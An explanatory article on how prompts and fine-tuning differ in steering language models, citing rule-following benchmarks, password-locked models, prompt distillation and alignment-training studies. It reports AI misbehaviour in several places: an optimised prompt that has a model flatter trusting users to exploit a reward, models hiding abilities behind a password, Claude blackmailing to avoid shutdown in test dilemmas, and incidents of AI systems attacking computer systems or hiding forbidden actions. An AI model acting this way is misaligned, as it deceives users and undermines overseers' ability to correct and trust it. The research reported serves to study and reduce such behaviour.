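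Wahi's optimisation system therefore checks each edit in three steps. Fixed rules first reject an edit if, for example, it adds too many examples or changes the required output format. A language model then judges whether the edit is general, clear and possible to carry out, but its approval can't override a rejection by the rules. If the edit passes both checks, the system runs the new prompt on the training cases and reverses the edit if the pass rate falls. In about fifty rounds of optimisation, it reversed six edits this way. On one set of cases, the pass rate had dropped from 88.9% to 33.3%, whereas repeated runs of an unchanged prompt usually differed by no more than one case.

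A human reader might have rejected some of those edits, but Wahi's conclusion that "no reading of a patch establishes how it will behave" applies to any reader. A reader can confirm that a prompt tells the model to flatter trusting users, and can then delete the instruction. To find out whether the flattery has stopped, someone has to run the edited prompt with both kinds of user and judge the answers by something other than the reward the optimiser learned to exploit.

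## What does fine-tuning hold in place that a prompt does not?

A prompt affects the model only while it is in the input, and its influence depends on the rest of the input, since a long conversation or a conflicting request draws on the same attention. Fine-tuning changes the weight matrices that process every token, so the change is present in every call, whatever the input.

Removing a prompt restores the original model exactly, whereas undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights. An operator can also detach a LoRA, unless someone has merged it into the weights and discarded the originals.

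A single frozen model can also serve many purposes at once with different system prompts, such as one for a bank and one for a school. Full fine-tuning takes more storage because it needs a separate copy of the weights for each purpose.

Changing a model's weights requires access to them or to a provider's fine-tuning service, but anyone who can send the model text may weaken its system prompt by adding to the input. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, point out that nobody directly programs models to prioritise system prompts over users' messages. Models learn this priority in training, so they can get it wrong.

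### Long conversations

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models keep to rules over 50 turns of conversation. It took rules from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and removed those that models tend to follow anyway. A simulated user stated the rules and then asked an unrelated question at each turn. A turn counted as a success only if a language model judged that the answer followed every rule in force. The table gives the fall in accuracy from the first turn to the last, both as an average over 11 models and for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

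| How the user gave the rules | Average fall | Best model's fall |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three rules, one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | Up to 12% |

The 63% is partly an effect of the design, because those conversations start with one rule and end with three. But after the third rule was added, accuracy was also lower than in conversations that had three rules from the start, so adding rules gradually seems to make them harder to follow.

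When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. A model can therefore still follow a new rule after many turns. But accuracy then fell faster than it had at the start, so the length of the conversation still had an effect.

One possible cause is that attention is spread more thinly in a long text, which also weakens a trained prefix. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds and proposed this kind of decay as an explanation. The model's own answers may add to the problem, because an answer that breaks the rule becomes an example for the next one.

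The decline can level off. In *Drift No More?* (2025), drift stopped growing, and reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. Canaverde and colleagues' replacement rules also suggest that a recent instruction works better than an old one. A fragment that a program adds after every user message might therefore keep its effect longer than a system prompt at the start, but it would use more input tokens.

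Two features of SEQUOR limit what it shows about system prompts. The rules came from the user, and models may treat a developer's rules differently. Also, if a conversation exceeded a model's context length, the program kept only a sliding window of it, so the model could not follow a rule that had dropped out of that window.

### Many rules at once

Mu and colleagues tested how many system prompt rules a model can follow even in a short conversation. They took the prompt of a real adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules, each requiring the model to output particular text under a particular condition. The rules didn't conflict with each other or with the user. All five models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, did reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates approached zero as the number rose to 20. The real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected averaged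 5.1 such rules.

This is partly arithmetic, since a model that follows each of 20 rules 95% of the time, with independent failures, follows all of them only 36% of the time. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured both rates on 15 models, using simple programs to check the answers. With eight rules, models followed each one about 41% of the time but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. The strongest model's rate of following every rule fell below 50% at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

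If the failures were independent, a 41% success rate per rule would mean that all eight rules were followed only 0.08% of the time. The true figure is about 70 times higher, so the failures must cluster, with some models or prompts getting nearly everything right and others getting most things wrong. A low average therefore doesn't mean that every prompt with eight rules is bound to fail.

Rules can also interfere with each other. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro followed a limit on characters per line 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule. With five other rules in the prompt, the rates fell to 20% for Gemini and 2% for Claude.

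How many rules a model can follow depends heavily on the type of rule. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) used rules that replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 of them with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. Even at 95%, a text with 40 replacements would have only about a 13% chance of being entirely correct if the errors were independent. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a point, then declined sharply.

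These benchmarks compare prompted models only with one another, so they measure how often prompts fail but not how much better models would do if they were trained to follow the same rules without a prompt. Mu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on realistic examples made models considerably better at following system prompts. How well a prompt controls a model therefore depends partly on the model's training.

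### When a user asks for something else

A user can override a system prompt without trying to. In one of Mu and colleagues' test cases, the system prompt instructs the assistant to write sales emails and not to engage with other topics. A user who can't work out how to cancel a subscription asks for an email to Apple's chief executive. GPT-4o declined and offered help with sales emails, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email.

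In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. When given only one instruction, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When given both, the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

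To check whether the system prompt had any special authority, they also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Moving that instruction to the system prompt raised Gemma-4-31B's compliance by 45 percentage points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 29. Wording that stressed the system prompt's authority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points and had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. A better-worded prompt helps only if training has made the model respond to that kind of wording.

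When Llama-3.1-8B doesn't follow the system prompt, the cause isn't simply a failure to process it. A simple classifier could predict which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow from its activations just before the answer, with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% from the type of conflict and the wording alone. Adding a vector to one layer's activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on a subset of four conflicts.

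*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on a wider range of rules, including limits on topics, disclosing information and using tools. Some user requests asked directly for a violation, while others led to one indirectly, such as a request for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt bans the word "example". The models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, and did worst on rules about which tools they could use.

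It is sometimes better for the model to follow the user than the system prompt. Someone who writes to a shop in French may be better off with a French answer, even if the system prompt specifies English. But a developer can't rely on the system prompt to control which rules users may override. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this control either, because the user's message is still part of the model's input and the model may follow it.

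### Abilities that prompts fail to bring out

Prompting can also fail because nobody finds the right prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities in models. They fine-tuned each model to answer well when a password surrounded the question and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding task, for example, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion unless it received the password.

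They then tried to restore the ability by fine-tuning, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries much less information. Training on one type of problem usually restored performance on the others too, even when each type had its own password.

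These results depend on good demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, performance often stayed far below what the password produced, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the coding ability but worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which may not exist if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task.

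The locks may also have been unusually easy to remove. In a smaller experiment, models that had learned the locked behaviour from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. Naturally hidden abilities might depend on context in more complicated ways than password-locked ones do.

The locked models illustrate how hard it can be to find a prompt that works. If most prompts without the password lead to equally poor answers, an optimiser can't use their scores to guide its search, whereas fine-tuning gets a training signal from every token of a single demonstration. The experiment doesn't show that any ability is beyond the reach of prompts, because the password is itself a prompt that works. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that supply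 the ability, such as a dictionary for a translation task.

An optimiser might still find another prompt that unlocks these models. Greenblatt and colleagues consider them a poor test of prompting methods because they made no special effort to make the locks resistant to clever prompts. However, the model locked on MMLU did learn to answer badly even when each question came with a correctly answered example, which is a common prompting technique.

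### Moving a prompt into the weights

Once a good prompt exists, fine-tuning can make its effect permanent. The method, usually called prompt distillation, has four steps.

1. Run the original model on many queries with the prompt, and record its answers.
2. Discard the answers that don't show the desired behaviour.
3. Delete the prompt from the records, leaving only queries and answers.
4. Fine-tune the model to give those answers to the bare queries.

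Without the filtering in step 2, the new weights $\theta'$ minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p,\,x)}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta'}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ are the original weights and $p$ is the prompt. The loss is lowest when the new model's answers to $x$ alone have the same distribution as the old model's answers to $p$ and $x$ together. Perfect training would therefore copy the prompt's failures as well. If the prompt produces short answers 90% of the time, so will the new weights, unless step 2 removes the long ones.

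In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used this method to reduce Claude's harmful behaviour in fictional dilemmas where a model could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 answers in which it had behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

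The model behaved well in both sets of training answers, so the good behaviour alone can't explain the difference. The extra instructions had made the model discuss its ethical reasons more actively, and training on that reasoning worked better than training on the right action alone.

Distillation can also copy a stronger version of a prompt than the model would normally follow. *DIAL* (2026) compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without an instruction and sets the training target to

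$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the target is the ordinary prompted model, and a higher $\alpha$ exaggerates the instruction's effect. Suppose the model is choosing between "thou" and "you", and an instruction to write like Shakespeare raises the probability of "thou" from 0.2 to 0.6. With $\alpha = 2$ the target is 0.9, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.38. The text becomes less coherent when $\alpha$ is above 2.

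Computing this target while answering users would take two runs of the model per token. DIAL instead trains a small network to edit the model's activations so that one run gives nearly the same probabilities. During training, the edited model continues its own text rather than the prompted model's, so it also learns what to do after a token that the prompted model wouldn't have chosen. DIAL is only a partial case of distillation because its network still needs the instruction as input, but this keeps the instruction easy to change. The network can also handle instructions that weren't in its training data.

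Full distillation removes the prompt's tokens from every call, and the model's behaviour no longer depends on text at the start of a growing conversation. But developers can no longer change the behaviour by editing a sentence, and if they discard the prompt, they lose a readable record of what they asked for. The training queries also limit how much of the prompt the model learns. If a prompt contains fifty refund rules and the queries involve only thirty of them, the recorded answers give the model little or no information about the other twenty. Facts that change often are better left in the prompt, since each change would otherwise require more training.

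### How far trained behaviour carries over

A weight change applies to every call, but the behaviour it was meant to produce may not appear in every call. Kutasov and colleagues compared several sets of training data on the fictional dilemmas.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
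| The same, with better reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training differs considerably from the test. It still matched the results of 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test's lowered the test score without improving results on such audits, so it mostly made the test less informative.

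The quality of the advice was essential. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that final rewrite, the rate was 19%, only slightly better than with no training.

Training can miss a whole type of use. Nearly all of the relevant training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is the main reason the models misbehaved when they had tools and could act on their own. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario text called the AI something other than Claude, so the trained character depended partly on a cue in the prompt.

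Anthropic ran its own tests on its own models, and low scores on them don't rule out misbehaviour elsewhere. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. He writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to understand such behaviour and to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment.

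The same fine-tuning can teach different things to different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how an AI should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. A set of examples usually fits several general rules, and what the model learned beforehand affects which of them it adopts.

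Later training can also weaken what earlier training put in place, though it doesn't always. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments at Anthropic, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training survived further reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it isn't clear which of these made Anthropic's changes last.
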